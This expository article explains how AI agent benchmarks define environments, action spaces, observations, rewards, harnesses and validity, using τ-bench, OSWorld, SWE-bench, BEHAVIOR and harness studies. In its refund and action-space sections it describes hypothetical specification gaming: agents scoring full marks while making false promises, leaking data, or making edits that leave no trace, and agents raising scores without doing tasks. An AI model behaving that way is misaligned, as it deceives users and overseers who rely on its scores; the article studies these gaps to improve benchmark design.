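# How agent benchmarks define the entities, actions and outcomes that agents are scored on

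## What must an agent benchmark define before it can give a score?

An agent benchmark is a standard test for AI systems that act. The agent being tested is a language model together with the software that runs it. It receives a task, such as fixing a bug or rebooking a flight, and works on it over several steps, looking things up, making changes and using the results to choose what to do next. The environment is everything the agent can observe or change during the test, such as a database, a copy of a website, a whole computer or a simulated house. A scorer, which can be a program, a person or another language model, then gives the run a numerical score. Companies and researchers use these scores to compare models and track progress.

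An agent benchmark tests an agent in a small working environment. Before the benchmark can give a score, its designers must define what that environment contains, what an agent can do in it, and which results earn points.

In an invented example, Ana Ruiz asks an airline's assistant to refund a basic economy ticket. She bought it four days ago without insurance, and the flight is running as planned. The airline's rules don't allow a refund in this case, so the assistant should decline. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a real customer-service benchmark built from the same kinds of parts. To turn Ana's request into a test, a designer has to define at least the following.

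| Decision | In the airline example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Ana's request, plus a written policy on which tickets the agent may cancel |
| Starting state | The contents of the database before Ana's first message |
| Entities (the things the environment can track) | Three tables: users, flights, reservations |
| Observations | The policy, Ana's messages and whatever a tool returns; never the database as a whole |
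| Action space (the actions the test allows) | Tools that read (look up a user or a reservation, search flights), tools that write (book, change or cancel a reservation, send a travel certificate), and messages to Ana |
| Rules of change | The cancellation tool marks a reservation as cancelled and records a refund, without checking the fare rules |
| Goal condition | The database must not change |
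| Scorer | A program that compares the database before and after, and returns 1 or 0 |
| Limits | 30 actions |

Several of these definitions could easily have been different. Yao and colleagues have the software enforce some rules, so a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. They leave other rules, including the airline's cancellation rules, for the agent to apply from its reading of the policy. If the cancellation tool's code rejected non-refundable tickets, no agent could make the mistake that the task tests for.

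The scorer accepts exactly one final database, so the instructions for each simulated customer must rule out every other legitimate ending. If the instructions gave no preference between two credit cards, a competent agent could fail for charging the wrong one. The team ran more than 40 trials of each retail task to look for such ambiguities, and rewrote the instructions to remove them.

Benchmarks set different starting states and limits. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop computer, starts many tasks partway through someone's work, with software already open, because people often want help at that point. In the paper's experiments, agents could take at most 15 steps. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a test on electricity-grid studies, limits the use of one resource-intensive tool. The agent may run exact checks on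 only 80 of 1,035 possible double outages, so it has to choose which ones to check.

### The same task as a decision process

Papers in the field usually write such a definition as a partially observable Markov decision process, a format from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions:

$$\langle S, A, O, T, R \rangle$$

- $S$, the state space, is the set of all conditions the environment could be in. One state is one complete filling-in of the airline's three tables, together with the conversation so far.
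- $A$, the action space, is the set of tool calls and messages open to the agent.
- $O$, the observation space, is the set of things the agent could get to see.
- $T: S \times A \to S$, the transition function, gives the state that follows when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state.
- $R: S \times A \to [0,1]$, the reward function, gives the points.

A run begins in a starting state $s_0$ with an instruction $u$. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ based on everything it has seen and done so far, and $T$ gives the next state $s_{t+1}$. This repeats until the agent says it is finished, the customer ends the conversation or the run hits its limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives $o_t$ but never $s_t$ itself, so it has to look up Ana's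 reservation to confirm what kind of ticket she holds.

*VitaBench* (2025) adds the set of possible instructions as a sixth component, while Xie and colleagues treat the instruction as one more observation. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and is part of the environment, so $T$ is deterministic for database tools and random for messages. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) uses the same notation to classify τ-bench failures. It counts a wrong tool argument as a fault in the action, a policy breach as a fault in the transition, and an invented customer message as a fault in the observation.

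Yao and colleagues define the reward as $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one the designers prepared, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, such as the sum a customer would save. Ana's task requires no such information, so $r = 1$ if the database $D$ is unchanged at the end of the run ($D_{\text{end}} = D_{\text{start}}$), and 0 otherwise. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, defines the reward over the whole sequence of actions and states, which makes it possible to score how an agent reached its result. A final-state check cannot do this because it looks only at the environment when the run ends.

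In reinforcement learning theory, the reward function $R$ defines the task, so the best behaviour is whatever collects the most reward. A benchmark designer writes $R$ as a proxy for an intended outcome that the tuple doesn't represent, such as a customer being treated honestly and according to the rules.

A score can differ from how well the agent did what the designers wanted because the state $S$ omits something. If the assistant falsely promises Ana a refund and she spends money she does not have, no table records her bank balance. The reward function $R$ can also ignore something that $S$ contains. The state includes the conversation, and therefore the false promise, but $R$ compares only databases. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own formula, a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode, since an agent might process a return without the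 explicit confirmation that the policy demands. An agent that exploits such a gap, meeting the literal scoring rule without doing what the designers wanted, engages in specification gaming.

### What the refund test can and cannot register

The goal condition does catch the task's central error. If the agent cancels the ticket and refunds Ana, the reservations table changes and the score is 0. The agent also scores 0 if it sends her a travel certificate as an apology or cancels a stranger's booking by mistake, because the comparison covers all three tables. The score doesn't measure the size of an error, so an agent that issues one unauthorised certificate gets the same 0 as an agent that cancels every reservation in the system.

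Five agents could all leave the database as they found it and score 1, despite behaving very differently. One looks up the reservation, explains the fare rule and declines. Another declines without looking anything up and happens to be right. A third tells Ana that her money will arrive within a week. A fourth reads her another passenger's home address, which a read tool supplied. A fifth renames the passenger on somebody else's booking and then restores the old name, which leaves no trace because the tables keep no history. An agent that never replies also scores 1. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found this flaw in τ-bench itself.

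The check can also fail an agent that followed the rules. The τ-bench policy lets customers change the cabin on any ticket, including basic economy, if they pay the difference, and it lets them cancel any business ticket. Read literally, the policy allows Ana to upgrade to business and then cancel. An agent that did this with her consent would change the database and score 0. Whether it deserved 0 depends on what the airline meant by its rules, which $R$ doesn't specify. The designer would have to close the loophole in the policy or state in Ana's brief that she will not pay for an upgrade.

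A benchmark can score a behaviour once its designer includes that behaviour in the definition. Xie and colleagues include a FAIL action that an agent uses to declare a task infeasible, and they reward it when the task really is infeasible. A "decline" tool with a field for the reason would work similarly. An agent that stayed silent would then score 0, but one that read out a stranger's address could still score 1.

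### Environment, harness and scorer

The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to the environment. It supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and passes actions to the environment. Mylonas and colleagues keep the environment, harness and scorer separate. The environment holds the public grid data and the tools. An adapter, part of the harness, reads each command the model writes, checks it against the budget and runs it. The scorer stays hidden until the agent submits its report, then recomputes the physics from scratch.

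Their adapter also repairs harmless formatting errors and counts the repairs. Suppose a model types Ana's reservation number in lower case. One harness silently corrects it and the run continues, while another returns an error and the model gives up. If the task requires a booking, the two runs could get different scores even though the environment and scorer are the same. Strictly speaking, then, a benchmark score describes a model in a harness. Papers use the word "harness" loosely, though. *TOBench* (2026), for example, applies "executable harness" to a whole task instance, including the environment.

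Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that verification should be a separate part of a benchmark. In their account, the scoring function assigns credit, and verification supplies evidence that the agent earned it in a way consistent with the ability being measured. For Ana's task, the scorer would still compare databases. Verification would check the trace, the record of what the agent saw and did, to see whether the agent ever opened her reservation.

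### Three kinds of validity

Whether a score supports the claim people make with it depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability or tendency it is said to measure. Psychologists use the term for tests of things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes the steps that lead to such a claim. A designer picks a phenomenon (say, multi-step mathematical reasoning), represents it by a task (school word problems), scores the task with a metric (exact match with the right answer) and then makes a claim about the phenomenon. Each step can fail. In the paper's review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented evidence of construct validity. The review stops at 2024 and gives no separate rate for agent benchmarks.

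Zhu and colleagues define two narrower conditions for agent benchmarks. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity holds when a passing result means that the agent did the task. Ana's case fails both. An agent that cannot read fare rules can pass by staying silent, which violates task validity. The agent that promised her a refund also passes without doing what the task called for, which violates outcome validity. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on improving published scientific models, applies both conditions. It keeps the agent away from the held-out test data to protect task validity, and has a separate agent compute the score to protect outcome validity.

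A benchmark could satisfy both conditions and still mislead readers about the ability it is meant to measure. Yao and colleagues checked for this by removing the policy document from the agent's instructions. The success rate of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. They infer that most of the retail successes came from common sense about how shops work. GPT-4o's retail score was therefore weak evidence that it could follow written rules, which is much of what the benchmark was meant to test.

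### From Atari games to simulated customers

Benchmarks specified observations, actions and rewards before language-model agents existed. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned Atari 2600 games into a common test. The observation was a screen image, the action space was the joystick's 18 possible inputs, and the reward was usually the change in the game's own score. It included an optional time limit because an agent in Tennis could make a game last forever by never serving. In the paper's reinforcement-learning comparison, taking no action got the best result in Tennis and two other games.

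In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) gave many such environments one interface. A reset command returns the first observation. A step command takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal that shows whether the episode is over. They standardised the environment and deliberately left the agent open. They also promised a new version number whenever an environment changed, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. *Gymnasium* (2024) is the maintained successor.

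With language models, researchers extended the format to office work and software. Zhou and colleagues served their websites through Gym-style interfaces and wrote 812 tasks for them. Their best agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code and returns a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes the project's own tests. The first runs had no agent loop; a search program picked some files, and the model wrote its patch from those. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems that way, and 4.8% when given the files that the human fix had changed.

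In 2024, OSWorld widened the action space to everything a mouse and keyboard can do, and used 134 evaluation functions to score its 369 tasks. The same year, τ-bench added a simulated customer who converses with the agent. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer can also act, and a phone user has 30 tools of their own. When the complaint is that mobile data does not work, the agent earns its reward only if the user's side of the database shows that the fault is fixed.

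## How do benchmarks decide what exists in the test and what the agent can see?

Benchmark designers fill an environment in one of two ways. Some list every entity themselves, as τ-bench does with its airline's users, flights and reservations. This makes the entities easy to check but omits anything the designers didn't think of. Others copy working software, such as a website or an operating system, which brings in thousands of entities that nobody had to describe, but seldom the people who use the software or the events that occur during use.

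### Records in a database

In τ-bench, an entity is a record with fixed fields. An airline reservation has an ID, a customer, a trip type, flights, passengers, payment methods, a booking time, bags and insurance. Yao and colleagues designed the fields by hand and kept them as simple as they could, so that the database, tools and policy would stay consistent. GPT-4 then wrote most of the code that generated the records. For the retail shop, this code generates 500 customers from 30 first names, 30 surnames and 20 American cities. Every customer has one address. The code skips a second card of the same brand, so no customer has two Visa cards.

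The fields limit which problems a customer can have. A retail order is pending, processed, delivered or cancelled, or has one of a few other statuses for requested returns and exchanges. If a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong house, the order's status is "delivered", and the agent has no field in which to record that the customer never got it. The airline policy also fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. The test ends with the conversation, so a refund due in five to seven business days never arrives.

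*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) uses a similar design in ten domains and has the agent generate an on-screen form for the customer to fill in. Success still means an exact match with a prepared final database, so a fact without a field still can't affect that comparison. (Some other benchmarks do without working tools, and a language model makes up each tool's reply.)

### Copies of real software

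Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's sites with open-source programs that many real sites use, and filled them with data from the real web. *SkillWeaver* (2025), which tests agents on WebArena, lists five kinds of site: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects, a content management system and a map. A task can involve several sites. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, plan an efficient route and write it into a file in the right software project.

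WebArena keeps its sites off the live web because CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors) and changes to content and settings would have made it unfair to compare agents tested at different times. An agent in WebArena therefore never sees a product sell out during a task or gets a reply from a stranger to its forum post.

Copying a website by hand takes a lot of work. *WebAnything* (2026) describes a program that rebuilds real websites automatically from what a browser can observe. The program's own checks can miss differences between the copy and the original. These differences may arise because the program built a feature wrongly or because it never observed the feature properly. For example, if it never added items to a basket, it could not learn about a discount that appears only at checkout.

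OSWorld copies a whole computer, so its designers didn't have to describe files, windows and settings one by one. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), each task has one saved starting copy of the machine, one goal and one evaluation script, with no systematic variation. OSWorld also has no automated check that the starting configurations are feasible and coherent. The machine has no second user, so nobody else changes a spreadsheet while the agent is working on it, as can happen with a shared spreadsheet in an office.

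In SWE-bench, the entities are the files of a software project as they stood before its maintainers fixed a bug. Current runs put each project in a container, an isolated software environment with the right version of everything the project needs. The maintainers are absent, so an agent that finds a problem report unclear can't ask them about it. Hua and Lian (2026) add in *WorkWorlds* that the repositories have no roles or permissions. A developer in a company might need a colleague's approval before changing a payment module, but a SWE-bench agent can't fail by skipping that step.

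### A household goal written in predicates

*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li et al., 2021) simulates 100 household activities chosen from a US government survey of how people spend their time. Its simulator tracks properties of each object, such as position, temperature, wetness and cleanliness. Writing goals in exact coordinates would be impractical, since a plate can be in a cabinet in endlessly many positions. The paper therefore introduces BDDL, a language for writing goals with predicates. A predicate is a statement about one or two objects that is either true or false, such as cooked(apple) or onTop(plate, table).

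Each activity consists of a set of acceptable starting states, $S_0$, and a set of acceptable final states, $S_g$. The agent starts in a state in $S_0$ and succeeds if it reaches any state in $S_g$.

Suppose the activity is clearing up after dinner for two. A designer might write the following goal (an invented example), with $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the plates, $t$ for the table, $c$ for the cabinet and $k$ for the kitchen counter:

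$$\neg\text{stained}(p_1) \wedge \neg\text{stained}(p_2) \wedge \neg\text{stained}(t) \wedge \big[(\text{inside}(p_1,c) \wedge \text{inside}(p_2,c)) \vee (\text{onTop}(p_1,k) \wedge \text{onTop}(p_2,k))\big]$$

In words, the plates and the table must be clean, and the plates must both be in the cabinet or both be on the counter. To score partial results, the software rewrites the goal as a list of complete alternatives $C_i$, each a set of simple statements that must all be true. This goal has two alternatives, one for the cabinet and one for the counter, with five statements each. The score is the largest fraction of true statements in any alternative:

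$$Q = \max_i \frac{|\{l \in C_i : l \text{ is true}\}|}{|C_i|}$$

If the robot puts both clean plates in the cabinet but leaves the table dirty, four of the five cabinet statements are true and two of the five counter statements are true, so $Q = 0.8$.

The goal has no statement about the cabinet door, the water on the floor or the wine glass that the robot knocked off the table. The designer could add one about the door, but only after thinking of it. Other facts aren't represented at all. The 2021 simulator doesn't model flexible materials, so no goal can require a folded tea towel. The simulated house also has no residents, and the state doesn't record whether someone wanted to keep the leftovers. Srivastava and colleagues do measure how much the agent disarranges the house, but report this under efficiency, separately from $Q$.

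Since people disagree about what a chore involves, the benchmark has two definitions for each activity. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) extends the approach to 1,000 activities and collects the definitions from the public. Its designers took the possible objects from 5,000 articles on WikiHow, a website of household instructions, and mapped them to 2,964 kinds. Objects that people own but rarely mention in instructions are likely to be missing.

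The choice of objects can change the results a great deal. Srivastava and colleagues trained agents on tasks with a single predicate. On a cooking task, the agent scored $Q = 1$ when the same object always started in the same place, 0.66 when the starting position varied, and 0.265 when the object varied too. On a soaking task, the same changes reduced the score only from 1 to 0.925.

They also tested how much the agents' limited view mattered. The agents normally worked from camera images, depth readings and the position of their own body. On the 12 simplest full activities, agents that controlled the robot's movements directly scored 0 even when given the complete state. Agents with ready-made actions such as "grasp" had partial success in five activities with the complete state and in one without it.

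### Customers played by language models

A customer is harder to represent than a plate or a reservation. In τ-bench, a language model (originally GPT-4) plays the customer from a short brief that gives a name, a request and some preferences. In one brief, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and she is in debt, sad and short with people. The model sees the brief and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. Yao and colleagues describe a run in which the customer wanted a less bright lamp and accepted the one the agent suggested without checking its features.

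For *τ²-Bench*, reviewers read conversations and marked each point where the simulated customer broke its instructions, misused a tool or behaved unnaturally. The error rate was 47% for airline conversations, 40% for retail and 16% for the new telephone-support tasks. For errors that made the task impossible, the rates were 13%, 12% and 6%. The 6% is three of 50 conversations, although the table's caption reports none. *τ²-Bench* attributes the lower telephone-support rates to the simulated phone. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer can check with a tool instead of inventing an answer.

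Working through a customer also makes the task harder. In one comparison, when the agent received a written summary of the fault and controlled the phone itself, GPT-4.1 solved about 18 percentage points more of the telephone tasks, and o4-mini about 25 points more.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer. The participants covered all 165 τ-bench tasks three times, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The same agent then served 31 different simulated customers. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

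Most of the general-purpose models produced higher success rates than people did. The four models that developers had trained to imitate people produced lower ones, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attributed to difficulty following the brief. The simulated customers tended to be wordier and politer than people, and to give more details at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's. When the team instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person on 50 tasks, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

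In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the retail customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, chosen to range from easy to hard. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 39.0% of conversations on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs, and in 30.8% on tasks it had never solved in simulation. Simulated customers therefore did not make every task look easier, though chance may explain part of the second result, since an agent that fails a task five times can still succeed on the sixth try.

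The results also depended on who the customer was. GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. A benchmark can't show such a gap if its simulated customers all write in much the same way.

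Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Participants caused most of the failures with people by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. In both studies, people were acting out a stranger's request. Someone with a real parcel to return would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates with participants may underestimate those with real customers.

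### The documents an employee can see

Designers also choose which documents an agent receives. Claude 2, for example, scored much higher on SWE-bench when it received the right files. Benchmarks for office work often supply a few files that an expert picked for the task. Hua and Lian measured how much this selection changes scores.

One benchmark is set in PharmaCo, a fictional company created before any tasks were added. Its materials are historical records donated by a real pharmaceutical company, stripped of identifying details and rewritten. Three settings determine what an agent can see: the version of the company's materials, the date, and the employee's "seat", meaning a job with its permissions. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, turned real events from the donor's past into eight tasks, which have 72 scoring criteria in total.

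Each expert also picked a set of files for every task, with a median of nine files per set. An employee in manufacturing science or quality control could see 775 files. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs. Only the materials differed between the two conditions.

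With the expert-picked files, agents passed 76.7% of the criteria. With everything visible, they passed 68.0%. Hua and Lian also recorded whether the agent had actually opened and read enough evidence to meet each criterion. It had done so for 90.4% of the criteria with expert-picked files, and for 72.8% with everything visible. The results varied by task:

| Task | Passed, everything visible | Passed, expert-picked | Evidence read, everything visible | Evidence read, expert-picked |
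|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability update | 64.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 88.5% |
| Overwrap position | 68.9% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 92.2% |
| Validation defense | 78.7% | 65.7% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Authority response | 66.7% | 78.0% | 71.0% | 95.8% |
| Records integrity | 66.7% | 84.3% | 73.8% | 92.4% |
| Supplier-change audit | 59.4% | 86.5% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Shelf-life assessment | 70.0% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 88.1% |
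| Qualification sweep | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 93.2% |

The agents did worse with more files mainly because they didn't find the right ones. When they had read the evidence, they passed 84.2% of the criteria with everything visible and 82.7% with the expert-picked files, so the extra documents didn't seem to confuse them. When they hadn't read it, they passed only 23.2% and 22.2%. The overall pass rate combines the two cases:

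$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{read})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{read}) + P(\text{not read})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not read})$$

With everything visible, the raw counts give a pass rate of $0.729 \times 0.842 + 0.271 \times 0.232 \approx 0.68$. If the agents had read the evidence as often as they did with expert-picked files, and nothing else had changed, the pass rate would have been $0.904 \times 0.842 + 0.096 \times 0.232 \approx 0.78$. From unrounded counts, Hua and Lian get 78.4%, slightly above the agents' actual pass rate of 76.9% with expert-picked files. The difference in how often agents read the evidence is therefore large enough to account for the whole gap in pass rates.

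This calculation assumes that agents would do as well on the evidence they missed as on the evidence they found. The missed evidence may belong to harder criteria, and then better access would help less than calculated. Hua and Lian call the pass rates after reading "descriptive" for this reason.

The result was the opposite for validation defense. Agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but the share of criteria they passed was 13.0 points lower with the expert-picked files. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that agents needed to make sense of the evidence. The omission was clearer in authority response, where the second expert had left out an excerpt that all 14 criteria depended on. Agents would have had no proper way to complete the task without it, but a check before the runs led the expert to add it.

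Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the 19.8-point gap between the best and worst agents with everything visible. The 6.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of the choice of expert, because it includes ordinary variation between runs. In three of the eight tasks, both experts picked the same files. In one of these, shelf-life assessment, agents scored 3.3 points lower with the first expert's set than with the full collection. Their average across the two sets was 3.3 points higher than with the full collection, so they must have scored about 10 points higher with the second expert's set. The largest difference in the study, 13.3 points, was therefore between two identical sets of files.

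The three agents ranked in the same order in both conditions, but the gap between the top two narrowed. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.5% when everything was visible and 85.8% with the smaller sets of files picked by experts. Grok 4.6 gained 12.8 points with the smaller sets and reached 78.1%, which cut Opus 5's lead over it from 14.2 points to 7.7. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 7 points and reached 66.7%. Hua and Lian infer that much of Opus 5's original lead came from skill at finding evidence, which the smaller sets hardly test.

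The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covers only one company and eight tasks. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point difference in pass rates runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. The evidence for a difference in access is stronger, with an interval from 10.3 to 24.3 points. In the tasks where Hua and Lian report the share, the experts selected about 1% of the visible files, and larger selections might give different results. PharmaCo is also static, like OSWorld, so no colleague edits a document or answers a question during a run. Hua and Lian have released their results and a fictional sample company, but not PharmaCo itself, so other researchers would have to test the finding on a different company.

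## How does the choice of permitted actions change the result?

Hua and Lian changed only which files agents could see. A designer can also keep the materials the same and change what agents may do with them. Agents in current benchmarks act through a short list of named moves, a set of functions, the numbered parts of a web page, a mouse and keyboard, or a command line. Each action space makes some mistakes easy and others impossible, and the same model can score more than twice as high with one as with another.

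### One request, five action spaces

In an invented example, Leo Marsh has moved house. He asks an online shop to send order 4417, a lamp that hasn't shipped yet, to 9 Mill Lane instead of 14 Elm Street. His other open order is a present for his old flatmate and should still go to Elm Street.

| Action space | What the agent does | Mistakes it can make | Mistakes it can't make |
|---|---|---|---|
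| Named moves | Picks from "next order", "next saved address", "confirm" and "undo" | Confirming the wrong order or address | Misspelling the street |
| Typed function calls | Calls a change-address function with an order number, street and postcode | Giving the wrong order number, misspelling the street | Clicking the wrong button, leaving a form unsaved |
| Numbered page elements | Clicks element 27, then types into element 31 | Editing Leo's profile instead of the order, forgetting to save | Missing the button it chose |
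| Mouse and keyboard | Clicks at a point on the screen and types | All of the above, plus clicking beside the button or typing in the wrong box | Very few |
| Command line | Runs a command on the shop's database | Changing many orders at once | Clicking the wrong button |

The list of named moves prevents spelling mistakes, but the agent can't complete Leo's request if the shop hasn't saved his new address. With a function call, the shop's code can reject an order number that doesn't exist or an order that has shipped, but it can't detect that 9 Mill Road, another real address, is the wrong one.

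WebArena can show a page as text with a number for each element. The agent picks a number, and the software clicks that element. An agent that works with pixels has to judge an element's position from a screenshot, but it can also use things that have no number, such as a map drawn as a single image.

On the command line, the agent might tell the database to set the street to 9 Mill Lane on every open order where the customer is Leo Marsh. That one command also diverts the flatmate's present. If the rule against changing shipped orders is in the website's code, a command sent straight to the database can bypass it too. (An open command line can also give agents ways to raise their score without doing the task.)

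Designers sometimes keep the list of actions short. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. Each game offers some subset of five keys, an Undo action and an action that selects one cell of a 64-by-64 grid. The foundation wanted the difficulty to lie in each game's logic rather than in its controls.

The number of possible actions varies widely. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) counts 4 possible actions in games that use only arrow keys, 4,096 in games that use only clicks and 4,100 in games that use both. With $b$ possible actions at each step, there are $b^n$ sequences of $n$ actions, so there are 16 possible sequences of two arrow moves and almost 16.8 million of two clicks. Many clicks have the same effect, but a new player doesn't know which ones.

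### The same models with a screen and with commands

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) compared graphical and command-line control on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Each task had the same wording, starting state and final-state check in both conditions. Screen agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. Command agents had a library of ready-made commands, called skills, for each application. They could also use a shell (a program that runs typed commands) to inspect their environment, but were told not to edit files or databases directly.

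Three models took part in both conditions. The table gives the share of tasks they passed, first with the screen and then with commands.

| Model | All tasks | Spreadsheets | Web browser | Game-making program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% / 24.3% | 61.1% / 0.0% | 88.2% / 0.0% | 84.2% / 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% / 25.2% | 33.3% / 5.6% | 70.6% / 23.5% | 84.2% / 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% / 24.3% | 63.9% / 5.6% | 70.6% / 5.9% | 73.7% / 100.0% |

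Much of the gap came from missing commands. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final-state checks. After the team repaired the skills, the score of the best command agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, higher than any screen agent's. The team treats 69.3% as an upper bound because it used the checks to decide what to repair.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also classified 80 failures from the best agent of each type. They attributed 93.8% of the command failures to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. Of the screen failures, 61.3% came from carrying out a sequence of steps wrongly and 38.7% from not finding the right control. If a shop's skills had no command for changing an address, even a perfect agent would fail Leo's task and get the same score as an incompetent one.

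The command agents also ran in different harnesses from the screen agents, so the action space wasn't the only difference between them. Results have differed on other task sets. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 phone tasks chosen to suit the command line, and every command agent beat every screen agent. The command agents averaged 10.7 steps, about half as many as the screen agents. On tasks that spanned several apps, no screen agent succeeded more than 11% of the time.

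*OpenComputer* (2026) compared screen control with command control on 343 tasks that could be done either way. The screen agents passed more often, but the command agent, Claude Code, averaged 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 using a screen. Which type of control works better depends heavily on the tasks and commands that the designers supply.

### Different tools for the same coding task

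Harnesses can give a model different actions even when the task and the computer are the same. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tools in SWE-agent, a harness for fixing bugs in software projects. They include a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks code for errors, and a search tool. The smaller mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, which runs shell commands.

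A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked. Switching harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch tested three harnesses, and scores ranged from about 55% to 72%. A harness also sets the prompts and sampling settings, so the tools may explain only part of these differences.

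Brand and Denain found in their own runs that some models often couldn't call the tools they had, and so failed the problem. Even a model that knows how to fix a bug can score 0 for this reason. Giving a model fewer choices can help. GPT-4o solved 23% of the problems with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless, a harness that takes the model through fixed stages instead of letting it choose its actions.

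Researchers disagree about whether the harness matters more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports tests in which a better harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved them by only 2.5 to 5.0. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark with the opposite result, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. These figures depend on what each study included, since scores will vary more across a dozen models of very different strength than across a few similar ones.

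It may matter more that harnesses don't help every model equally. The score of model $m$ in harness $h$ can be written as

$$S_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's general advantage, $\beta_h$ is the harness's general advantage, and $\gamma_{mh}$ is how well the two fit together. If $\gamma_{mh}$ were always zero, a better harness would raise every score by the same amount and the ranking of models would never change.

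The choice of permitted actions can change how models rank. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks, Claude beat GPT in a harness called OpenHands but lost to it by up to 30 points in three others. Such reversals can't be seen when a benchmark uses only one harness, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) lists only one for τ-bench.

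### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness can change an agent's score without changing its permitted actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize when OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private set of games. Astra had the same game controls in both cases, but the harnesses differed in what it could remember.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The harness therefore determines how much of its history the model can use when it picks an action.

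The 62.7% headline score used the "max" reasoning setting, while the 99.9% score used "high". With both harnesses on "max", the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run was cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

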